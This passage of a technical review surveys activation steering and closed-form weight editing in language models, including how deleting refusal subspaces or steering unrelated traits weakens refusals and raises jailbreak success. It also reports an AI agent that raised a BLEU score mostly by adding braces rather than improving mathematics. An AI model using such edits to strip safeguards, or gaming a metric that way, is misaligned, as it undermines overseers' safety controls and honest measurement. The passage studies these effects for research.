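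The same difference d could also come from other contributions, such as (1.5, −1) from the target and (0.5, 1) from the rest. The second steering vector would then be better. By the counting argument, a model with more concepts than dimensions always allows such alternatives. Gao and colleagues therefore prove that no rule using only d and the steering vector can always identify the sensitive sector. They conclude that we can measure how steerable a concept is on average but can't reliably predict the outcome for a single input.

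The theorem is narrower than that conclusion. It rules out predicting the output probabilities from d alone, without the rest of the activation. But in an actual model, the original activations and the added vector together completely determine those probabilities. The theorem also allows any combination of concepts to be active. If only a few are active at once, as theories of superposition assume, it may be possible to recover which ones.

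Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, mainly with Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each test input, they estimated d from the activations of the prompt with and without an instruction to express the concept. They then split a standard steering vector into a part along d and a perpendicular part, and gradually shrank the perpendicular part. The concept appeared only at a larger dose, but the text also stayed coherent up to a larger dose. They had predicted this result, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, and the weaker steering could delay both the concept's appearance and the loss of coherence even if there were no cylinder.

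The prediction about single inputs has more direct support. If d determined the outcome, two inputs with similar differences should need similar doses before the concept appears. Across pairs of inputs, the correlation between similarity in differences and similarity in doses was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

They mapped the cylinder by optimising vectors for individual inputs and measuring the loss around them. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 between directions around it. For cylinders with random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. So the sectors seem to be real, but on average they matter much less than how far the vector pushes along the axis.

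If inputs differ in this way, the form of a fixed vector does limit its reliability, because a vector that falls in the sensitive sector for one input can miss it for another. An edit whose direction depended on the input could avoid this. The experiments compare only fixed vectors, so they don't show how much more reliable such an edit would be.

### The cost of finding a good vector

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that a useful single vector often exists and that the main obstacle is the effort of finding it. They use "rank-1 steering" to mean adding one fixed vector, not making a rank-one change to a weight matrix. Many studies use the same layer or dose for every concept, so a poor result may only show that the setting was wrong for that concept.

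One study searched for the best layer and dose for 20 concepts on three models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B. The concepts were mostly styles, such as apathy or describing everything in terms of cooking. Each search had 50 trials, each scored from 0 to 100. Some concepts worked well across a wide range of settings, but for others a small change in layer or dose ruined the result.

Before any steering, Robertson and colleagues measured how well the differences between paired activations agreed in direction at the last token of the prompt in each layer. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by 0.16 points on average, but restricting the search noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

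Some of the negative results are weaker evidence because the experiments tested a limited range of layers. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for all 50 behaviours. Liu's failed vectors acted between layers 11 and 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, while the refusal vectors that worked acted between layers 26 and 28, some at higher doses. In Billa's tests on the same model, accessibility for five kinds of question peaked between layers 25 and 31. Those questions had one-word answers, so the best layer for correcting a long chain of medical reasoning could be different. Still, Liu's experiments don't rule out a better vector at a later layer.

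Robertson and colleagues also found evidence that the form matters. They define a concept's granularity as

agreement between differences for the same question / agreement between all differences

A granularity near 1 means that the concept has much the same direction for every question. A high granularity means that different prompts for the same question give similar directions, but the direction changes from question to question. If two questions require perpendicular directions, the average is 45 degrees from each, so a steering vector along the average has only 71% of its length in the direction either question requires. Concepts with higher granularity took longer to search (a correlation of 0.44) and had lower best scores (−0.46). The second result fits Gao and colleagues' claim that different inputs need different vectors, although the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of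 the variation in the scores.

A fixed vector may be able to do better than these low scores. The search varied only the layer and the dose, and took the vector from an average of activation differences. Training the vector, as Gröger and colleagues did, might raise the scores of the difficult concepts. The count of trials can also mislead, because it measures progress towards the best score found in the same run. A concept can therefore look easy to steer even if that best score is poor.

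## What else changes when one behaviour is steered or projected out

Even a steering vector that reliably changes its target usually changes other behaviours too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures this most broadly, using vectors for about 50 behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each vector was a difference of average activations that demonstrably changed its target. The researchers applied it at five strengths that didn't make the text degenerate, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

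Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects, although answer length explained at most 19% of the effects.

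Many side effects were asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

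A linear model can explain this asymmetry if the direction that brings out a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers detect it. For behaviours A and B, let v_A and v_B be the steering vectors, and w_A and w_B the directions used for detection. Steering A then changes B in proportion to (w_B)ᵀv_A, while steering B changes A in proportion to (w_A)ᵀv_B. These two numbers can have opposite signs.

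Some side effects are small. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also changed carelessness, a correlated trait, but only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

### Subspace overlap and decision coupling

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, try to explain asymmetric side effects with two geometric quantities. They study six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiments use five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as copyright violations and deception. For each request, they record how the last token's activation differs between an instruction to comply and an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The two directions in which these differences vary most span a plane that represents the category. The edit is a projection that deletes this plane, and its effect is the change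 in the refusal margin:

log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

Subspace overlap measures how closely two categories' planes coincide. If the columns of A and B are k perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, then

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / k

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical planes, 0 for perpendicular ones, and ½ for planes that share one direction but are otherwise perpendicular. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 0.0005.

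Decision coupling is the angle between a category's plane and the decision subspace, which is spanned by the two directions most correlated with the refusal margin. A small angle means strong coupling. Sharma and colleagues remove the decision subspace before they compute overlap, because otherwise all the categories look alike.

An example with one direction per category shows how symmetric overlap can produce asymmetric effects. Suppose the margin is the first of three coordinates. Category A has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), at 37 degrees to the decision direction, and category B has the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6), perpendicular to it. Setting the first coordinate of each to zero and rescaling to length one gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8² = 0.64.

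Suppose a request from A has activation (8, 6, 0) and a request from B has activation (4, 8, 6). Deleting A's direction lowers A's margin from 8 to 0 and B's from 4 to −2.4. Deleting B's direction changes neither margin, because that direction has no component along the decision direction.

In the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, deleting a category's plane changed its own margin by 3.1 to 5.0 on average and the margins of other categories by 3.0 to 4.7. Deleting random planes changed margins by at most 0.025. The results for Gemma 2 9B, at the eighth layer from the end, show the pattern in detail:

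| Deleted plane | Angle to decision subspace | Change in own margin | Changes in the other four margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49° | −8.2 | −6.7 to −8.7 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75° | −7.9 | −7.0 to −7.9 |
| Copyright | 37° | +3.8 | +2.9 to +3.4 |
| Sexual content | 80° | +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.3 |
| Harmful | 57° | −0.5 | −0.2 to −0.3 |

Across layers and pairs of categories, the overlap between two categories' planes explained less than a fifth of the variation in the size of side effects in each of the three models. The side effects also depended on which plane was deleted. The "against policy" and "harmful" planes have an overlap of 0.22. Deleting the "against policy" plane lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, but deleting the "harmful" plane lowered the margin for "against policy" requests by only 0.21. The deception and sexual content planes have an overlap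 of 0.69. Deleting the deception plane lowered the margin for sexual content by 7.55, but deleting the sexual content plane raised the margin for deception by 1.03.

Sharma and colleagues' measurements give limited support to their conclusion that decision coupling helps explain the rest. On Gemma, the plane for deceptive requests has some of the largest effects even though it is far from the decision subspace. On Mistral 7B, deleting the plane closest to the decision subspace, at 35 degrees, changed margins by about 0.5, while deleting planes at 56 and 65 degrees changed them by 15 to 18. They also report that effects increased with angle in some of the larger models, which contradicts their conclusion.

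In the table, the size of an effect depends almost entirely on which plane the edit deletes and hardly at all on which category of request the model is judging. All five categories share one margin, and the deleted planes still contain the decision signal that the overlap measure leaves out. The experiment therefore shows mainly that several kinds of refusal share one final decision. This entanglement matters to a developer who wants to change only one kind of refusal, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the same edit would change honesty or mathematics. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern for sycophancy, but their "behaviours" were topics, such as history and science, also scored on one shared margin.

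They also varied the number of deleted directions on Gemma 2 9B. Deleting one direction per category changed that category's margin by 2.1 on average and the other categories' margins by 1.2. With two directions, the changes were 4.3 and 3.8. With three, the change in the target category stayed about the same, at 4.2, while the change in the others rose to 5.1. If the damage came from the edit's rank being too low, the third direction should have reduced it.

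This result comes from one layer of one model and covers only projections. A projection deletes every direction it includes, so adding a third direction forces it to remove more. A general linear edit of rank three could leave the third direction unchanged and do exactly what the rank-two projection does. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that these edits delete too little, but not against the idea that a more flexible function would do less damage.

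### Refusal as a side effect

Steering a trait that seems unrelated to safety can change how a model handles dangerous requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vectors for traits such as openness and hallucination on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful prompts, steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. On adversarial versions of those prompts, it raised the share by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50.

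Steering also affected responses to harmless prompts. The refusal direction here is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed partly along this direction sharply raised the false refusal rate, while one that pointed the opposite way lowered it.

General benchmarks were a poor guide to these changes. MMLU scores moved by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models, but Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points and Qwen 2.5 7B gained up to 12.3. Li and colleagues' claim that performance stayed virtually unchanged is therefore too strong.

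They attribute the changes in safety to overlap with the refusal direction. For one kind of adversarial prompt, a vector's cosine similarity to that direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five models, though only 2% in the smallest. Each of these figures rests on nine vectors. To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed the refusal component from each vector v before adding it:

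v → v − r(rᵀv)

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction and that the component they removed may be recreated by later layers. The high correlation may also be partly misleading, because vectors that point away from refusal may share another property that affects safety. Similarity to r would then predict the effect without causing most of it.

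*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested a much larger set of vectors and found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the effect on refusal. Both studies include a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflict. But they use different vectors, prompts and outcome measures, with one counting unsafe answers and the other scoring refusal as a behaviour. Until someone resolves the conflict, low similarity to the refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

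The side effects found also depend on the test prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In the evaluation of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues, the intended effect mostly carried over from English prompts to four other languages. But for 11 of the 13 methods compared in this test, the answers lost more relevance to the question than they had in English.

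### Separating a specific effect from a generic one

A steering vector can also have side effects on closely related behaviours, because it may change its target only through something the target shares with them. Xu and Sun (2026) test for this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, using two rival ethical theories: Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on whether it follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare the act brings about.

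To build a Kantian vector, they subtract the activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to reason as a Kantian. These instructions differ in two ways: only one asks for an ethical framework at all, and it names a particular framework. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors can therefore be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is what the vectors share and d is what distinguishes them. Comparing v_K with no steering, or with a random vector, can't reveal which part produced the effect. The competing-target test compares it with v_U instead:

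specificity = (Kantian score under v_K) − (Kantian score under v_U)

Suppose v_K raises a model's Kantian score from 0.30 to 0.50, and v_U raises the same score from 0.30 to 0.48. Only 0.02 of v_K's gain is then specific to Kantian reasoning, although the full gain would suggest successful control if v_K were tested alone. Xu and Sun compute this difference for both frameworks, average the two, and check whether the average's statistical upper bound is below 1/12, which is half a point on their six-point scoring scale.

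The main experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all 18 combinations of model, method and dose fell below that margin. At the lower dose, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of cases. In contrast, asking for a framework in the prompt shifted the difference between the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point in the requested direction.

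Weak steering explains part of this result. Even the larger dose was only a sixth to a half of the natural length of the activation difference, and many of the Qwen model's identical answers were its unsteered answers. But even at up to twice the natural length, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors reached the margin in only one model. A fixed vector can pass the test, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which share much less of their direction than the Kantian and utilitarian pair, passed in all three models at twice their natural length.

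The distinguishing part d makes up only 5% to 8% of the framework vectors' squared length. Steering along d alone achieved about 10% of the separation that prompting did, and larger doses achieved 25% to 40% before answer quality fell too far. The original vectors were therefore a poor choice, because a better constant shift existed.

Xu and Sun also tried giving each dilemma its own vector, computed from the model's activations on that dilemma under the two framework instructions. At its natural length, this vector worked no better than the fixed one. This may be because these edits change only the last prompt position and later ones, whereas an instruction in the prompt stays available to attention at its own token positions. Replacing the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from the prompted model also achieved at most a tenth of prompting's separation. Xu and Sun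 didn't test trained adapters or nonlinear edits, which might do better.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If side effects come from shared directions, some of them should be predictable from the unedited model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* fits a matrix W on ordinary text to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then applies a linear probe r for each behaviour to the result. The predicted effect of steering along v is therefore rᵀWv. Among the largest predicted effects, this method gave the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general.

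In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the token scores in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that move by more than a threshold, divided by the size of the change in token scores.

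A regression then predicted which unseen features would steer cleanly, using only properties available before steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy. The difference was 13% on GPT-2 small and 4% on Gemma 2 2B, and it was not significant on Pythia 70M. In GPT-2, the best single predictor of spread was how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features, which is consistent with the overlap account. In Llama and Pythia, the best single predictor was the feature's direct effect on the token scores.

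Collateral spread is only a proxy for damage, because some of the later features that change may be part of the intended effect. The comparison is also between features with different meanings. It can help a developer choose among several features that serve the same purpose, but not when only one feature represents the behaviour to be removed.

### Entanglement or a limit of form

There is good evidence that shared directions cause many of these side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A general disturbance of the model wouldn't depend on the vector's sign. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the vectors for different personality traits to be perpendicular reduced their overlap but made steering much less effective. This suggests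 that the shared part contributed to the intended steering, although a stronger intervention might have restored the effect.

But almost all of these experiments compare linear edits only with one another, so they can't show whether a richer edit, such as a conditional one, would have left the neighbouring behaviours unchanged.

The evaluation by Yang and colleagues compares simple and richer edits on the same task, but that task is adding concepts to answers rather than removing a behaviour. The figures below are averages over 50 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, with each quality scored from 0 to 2.

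| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained constant vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| LoRA patch | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The LoRA patch had a larger effect than the trained vector and did less damage on both measures, so expressing the concept didn't require as much damage as the vector caused. This favours the richer form, but doesn't show why it did better, because the methods can differ in where they act and how they are trained as well as in the function they apply. Prompting, which doesn't edit the model, did the least damage, so the unedited network could already express these concepts while staying fluent and relevant.

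## Rank-one and closed-form weight edits in language models

Unlike a steering vector, a rank-one weight edit has little effect on activations with only a small component along its input direction v, so a well-chosen v could leave the kept inputs nearly unaffected. The best-known ways of choosing v are closed-form: a formula gives the edit directly, without gradient training of the weights. Researchers developed these methods to change single facts and have since tried them on refusals.

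### A weight matrix as a store of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME can treat any matrix W as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k. In a language model's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the activation into a key. A second matrix turns the key into a value, which the block adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found evidence that blocks in the middle layers recall facts while processing the subject's name, so ROME edits the second matrix in one of them.

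Suppose k\* is the key for "Eiffel Tower" and v\* is a value that makes the model place the tower in Rome. The edit Δ must satisfy (W + Δ)k\* = v\*, and it should change the outputs for typical keys as little as possible. The average squared change over typical keys is

E‖Δk‖² = trace(ΔCΔᵀ), with C = E[kkᵀ]

where C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which ROME estimates from ordinary text. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier gives ΔC = ak\*ᵀ for some vector a, so Δ = a(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The requirement at k\* then determines a:

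Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This derivation allows Δ to have any rank, and the best edit has rank one, so a higher-rank change to the same matrix can't do better by this measure of damage.

For any other key k, the edit adds the intended change v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

s(k) = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The factor s(k) is 1 at k\* and grows with the similarity between k and k\*, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower should disturb text about the Louvre more than text about a train timetable. The term C⁻¹ makes similarity count for less along directions in which keys from ordinary text are large. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean squares of 4 and 1, and k\* = (1, 1). An unrelated key (2, 0) receives the full edit without C⁻¹ but only 40% of it with C⁻¹. A key such as (0, 1) receives 80% of the edit instead of 50%, but the average squared change over all keys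 falls from 1.25 to 0.8 times the squared length of the intended change. LEACE chooses its input direction by the same formula, with the difference between group averages in place of k\*.

MEMIT, which followed later in 2022, changes many facts at once. If K₁ contains their keys and R the wanted changes as columns, the edit to a matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

where λ sets how heavily old knowledge counts against new. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write both formulas with the identity matrix in place of C and conclude that neither method explicitly protects existing knowledge. The covariance does protect it, but only by making disturbances costly.

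Researchers now use ROME and MEMIT mainly as baselines. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared editing methods on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model correctly infers the consequences of a changed fact. On Qwen2.5 7B, ROME scored 0.15, the same as the unedited model, while putting the new fact in the prompt scored 0.44.

### Many edits in a row

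In August 2026, Singh also tested ROME and MEMIT as edits accumulated, measuring retention (whether earlier edits still hold) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). On GPT-2 XL, ROME's retention and locality had both fallen to zero by 25 edits, and ROME also collapsed on the larger GPT-J 6B. On GPT-J, MEMIT's retention and locality were both 1.0 at every recorded checkpoint.

The linear form can't explain why ROME lost the new facts. Twenty-five rank-one edits add up to a matrix of rank at most 25, and some matrix of that rank stores all 25 new values exactly if the keys are linearly independent. ROME computes each edit without regard to the earlier ones, so every new edit shifts the earlier facts by its own factor s(k). The locality of zero also suggests that the model broke down more generally, beyond interference among the 25 keys. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers,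 so it changes each matrix less, and it accepts an approximate match. Singh's comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, and only the second is purely a better choice of edit to a single matrix.

Singh concludes that weight editing isn't inherently unstable, but MEMIT also has limits. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The model's MMLU score fell from 69.5% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, and its score on school mathematics fell from 73.5% to zero. Its answers also contained almost none of the new facts.

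The order of edits can also matter. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested a different closed-form method, which deletes a fact by subtracting a linear function of the layer's input from its output. The method computes this function from the covariance of the inputs on sentences about the fact and on other sentences. Schessl deleted facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3 0.6B in both orders, then tested the model on a fact that neither edit targeted, that the Colosseum is in Rome. The loss on that answer was 0.85 nats in one order and 6.50 in the other, so the model gave the right tokens a typical probability of 43% and 0.15%, respectively.

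The order of the deletions matters because the method computes each one from the model's current activations, which earlier deletions have changed. Schessl also computed a series of three deletions in advance from the original model, which makes the order irrelevant because matrices add up to the same total in any order. The final weights of the two versions differed by 61% to 71% of the size of the whole edit, depending on the model. On Qwen3, the damage to the Louvre fact, which neither version targeted, was 2.82 nats when Schessl computed the deletions in advance and 6.93 nats when he computed them step by step. Both versions deleted the same facts with edits of the same form and strength, so the difference in damage came from how the method calculated the edits.

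Entanglement between facts also seems to matter. Swapping the order in which the facts about the two Paris landmarks were deleted changed the final weights by 81% to 100% of the edit's size, compared with 47% to 68% for the facts about the Eiffel Tower and the creator of Python. Later deletions also partly restored deleted facts. When Schessl deleted the Eiffel Tower fact from Qwen2 0.5B, the loss on that fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91, then fell to 4.85 after two unrelated deletions. A developer would therefore have to retest any removal after each later edit. The evidence comes from six facts, one edit strength and three models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, one of which predicted the facts poorly even before the deletions.

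### Keeping edits out of directions the model uses

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to guarantee that an edit leaves existing knowledge alone. It collects the keys of facts to protect and computes a projection P onto the directions that these keys leave unused, called their null space. For one fact, its formula reduces to

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(Pk\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀPk\* + λ)

This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, with Pk\* in place of C⁻¹k\* and a small constant λ for stability. A protected key has no component in the null space, so the edit leaves its output unchanged. In practice this guarantee is approximate, because real keys usually span the whole space and the method must treat directions in which they have small components as unused.

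Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the method's main results. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases, but its accuracy on questions about closely related subjects fell from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, it preferred the new answer in only 49% of cases, which is about chance with two answers. At around that point, its scores also began to fall sharply on reading comprehension and on XSTest, which checks refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts. GPT-J also dropped to chance at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the test.

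AlphaEdit requires the edited layer's output to stay the same for protected inputs, which is stricter than necessary. The output can change in directions that later layers ignore. *CrispEdit* therefore protects the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text. For a small change d to the weights, the damage is approximately

½ dᵀGd

where G is a curvature matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian. Within a layer, Ikram and colleagues approximate the curvature of a change that reads one input direction and writes to one output direction as the strength of the input direction times the loss's sensitivity to the output direction. The input strengths come from the same matrix C that ROME uses.

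Suppose the two input directions have strengths 4 and 0.01, and the two output directions have sensitivities 5 and 0.001. The four combinations have curvatures of 20, 0.004, 0.05 and 0.00001. With a threshold of 0.1, *CrispEdit* forbids only the first. A rule based on inputs alone, like AlphaEdit's, would forbid both combinations that use the strong input. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, every exact null-space edit also has zero curvature, so *CrispEdit* always has at least as many directions to choose from as an exact null-space method.

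The method then runs ordinary fine-tuning on five feed-forward matrices and removes the high-curvature part of every gradient step. The table compares methods after each changed 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. The first score is the share of new facts that the model stated correctly when prompted in a question-and-answer format. The second is the average score on MMLU and benchmarks of science, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction-following.

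| Method | New facts stated | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 64.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning one carefully chosen layer | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| *CrispEdit* | 80.5% | 63.8% |

The gain over fine-tuning came from a better choice of edit within the same form, since projecting the gradients only rules out some of the changes that fine-tuning could make. When Ikram and colleagues trained without the projection, the model's general abilities suffered badly. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer without projection still matched AlphaEdit's success in the question-and-answer format and left the average benchmark score almost unchanged. Without that format, however, the fine-tuned model stated only 25% of the new facts, compared with 57% for *CrispEdit*.

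The comparison with AlphaEdit is less controlled because *CrispEdit* also trains on the final answers, while AlphaEdit fits values computed in advance. Ikram and colleagues avoided this difference in an experiment on a small image classifier. They trained a digit classifier to recognise clothing, varying only which directions they protected. Protecting high-curvature directions gave a better balance between old and new accuracy than protecting strong activations.

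The conference abstract of *CrispEdit* reports that degradation averaged less than 1% across editing benchmarks and safety unlearning tasks. This average combines gains and losses. In the test above, the science score fell by 3 points and the mathematics score rose by 2.5. Each benchmark used only 200 questions, so random errors of about 3 points are normal. The benchmarks would also not detect damage to facts close to the edited ones, where AlphaEdit lost 20 points in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

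### From a steering vector to rank-one edits

Steer2Edit, which Sun and colleagues introduced in February 2026, turns a steering vector into rank-one edits of individual components. A component is either an attention head's output matrix or the column of weights through which a single feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream. Let W be the component's weights and v the steering vector for its block, scaled to length one. The edit is

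ΔW = λvkᵀ, with k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

Substituting this into the component's output along v gives

vᵀ(W + ΔW)h = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖) · vᵀWh

The edit therefore multiplies what the component writes along v by a constant factor. If the component writes nothing along v for some input, its output for that input doesn't change. Setting λ = −‖Wᵀv‖ gives a projection edit.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input:

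λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the edit's overall strength and how many components it leaves unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.1 is unchanged, one with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.2 gets λ = −1. The edit thus strengthens components that tend to write towards the wanted behaviour and weakens those that tend to write against it.

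Sun and colleagues measured safety as the refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak, and capability as average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. At matched capability, Steer2Edit scored 17.2% higher on safety than the strongest steering baseline and 9.8% higher on truthfulness. Before any edit, Llama 2 7B refused 60% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused about 66% after either moderate steering or Steer2Edit. At this similar rate of refusing harmless questions, the Steer2Edit model refused 88.1% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 60.5% for the steered model.

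These results favour an input-sensitive linear edit over a constant shift, but the methods also change different components. Steer2Edit reached 88.2% refusals at 28.0% accuracy, while a steering method that adds constant vectors to selected attention heads reached 70.5% at 27.2%. Sun and colleagues note that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form either, because each method selects its own components.

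A closer test replaces the input direction k with the component's average input and leaves the rest of the edit unchanged. The edit then has nearly the same effect on every input, much like a constant shift. On Llama 2, this replacement kept refusals at 88%, but accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. In the truthfulness test on Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 25.3%, and truthfulness fell slightly. On Gemma 2 2B, the replacement made little difference. Sensitivity to the input therefore seems to prevent some damage, at least in some models.

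Poorly chosen edits of the same form did even more harm. When Sun and colleagues edited all components instead of a few, Llama 2 refused almost none of the jailbreak prompts and its accuracy fell to 6.3%.

Steer2Edit also trained rank-one LoRA patches on examples of the wanted behaviour from the same data. The patches had hardly any effect, which the paper attributes to their limited capacity. But they could have expressed every Steer2Edit edit exactly. All components in a block share the same v, so their edits add up to a rank-one change in the block's output matrix, and the LoRA patches covered all of these matrices. Training therefore missed a good edit that the patches could express.

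Steer2Edit still does damage, and the amount depends on the model. Accuracy fell from 35.5% to 28.0% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 76.6% to 76.0% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which refused 98.2% of jailbreak prompts after the edit. The damage differed even though the edits had the same form, perhaps because the two models separate refusal from other abilities to different degrees.

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to refusals, using harmful prompts as keys, refusals as values and harmless prompts as the knowledge to protect. The refusal rate on Llama 2 rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, and accuracy barely changed. The single-fact formula may explain why. At the edited key, AlphaEdit makes only a fraction k\*ᵀPk\* / (k\*ᵀPk\* + λ) of the intended change. If harmful and harmless prompts use mostly the same directions, Pk\* is short and the edit does almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that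 null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour, but they edited only one layer in this test, which could also explain the failure.

### Random edits of the same size

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) compared chosen edits with random ones to check whether an edit changes a model's behaviour simply because any disturbance of that size would. In November 2026, they had an AI agent edit the weights of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B to raise its BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer.

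In one run, the agent changed 98,304 weights, and the score on second-order differential equations rose from 0.461 to 0.590. Random edits of the same size in the same layers gave scores between 0.463 and 0.468. Writing a random direction into the columns the agent chose gave 0.457. The gain therefore depended on the direction the agent found, and neither the size nor the location of the edit explains it.

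The same control can show whether damage comes from an edit's size. The original model solved 88% of these equations. After the agent's three edits it solved 80% to 84%, and after random edits 82% to 90%. With only 50 equations, these ranges are too close to show that the chosen edits did more harm. The agent had raised the BLEU score mostly by teaching the model to put braces in its formulas where the reference answers had them, not by improving its mathematics. A safety edit could similarly raise a refusal score by changing only the wording of answers.

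One of the agent's edits also shows how selective a rank-one edit can be. The agent combined the outputs of 85 neurons to detect where the model was about to choose a brace, with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and wrote a single direction into those neurons' columns. The edit is linear in the neurons' outputs, but it acts almost like a conditional edit because those outputs have already passed through a nonlinear function.

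In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra search three times for an edit that would make Qwen3.5 0.8B better at mathematics. All three edits changed the same feed-forward matrix in layer 23. One changed 1,023 weights in a single column and raised accuracy on a set of unseen problems by 29.45 percentage points. Another was a rank-one update that changed about a million weights and raised accuracy by only 5 points. A change to one column also has rank one, so neither rank nor the choice of matrix explains the difference.

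## LoRA patches compared with full fine-tuning

ROME and Steer2Edit compute the directions of a weight edit with a formula, whereas a LoRA patch learns them from examples. Full fine-tuning can learn from the same examples with no limit on rank, so comparing it with LoRA should help show whether low rank causes damage or prevents it.

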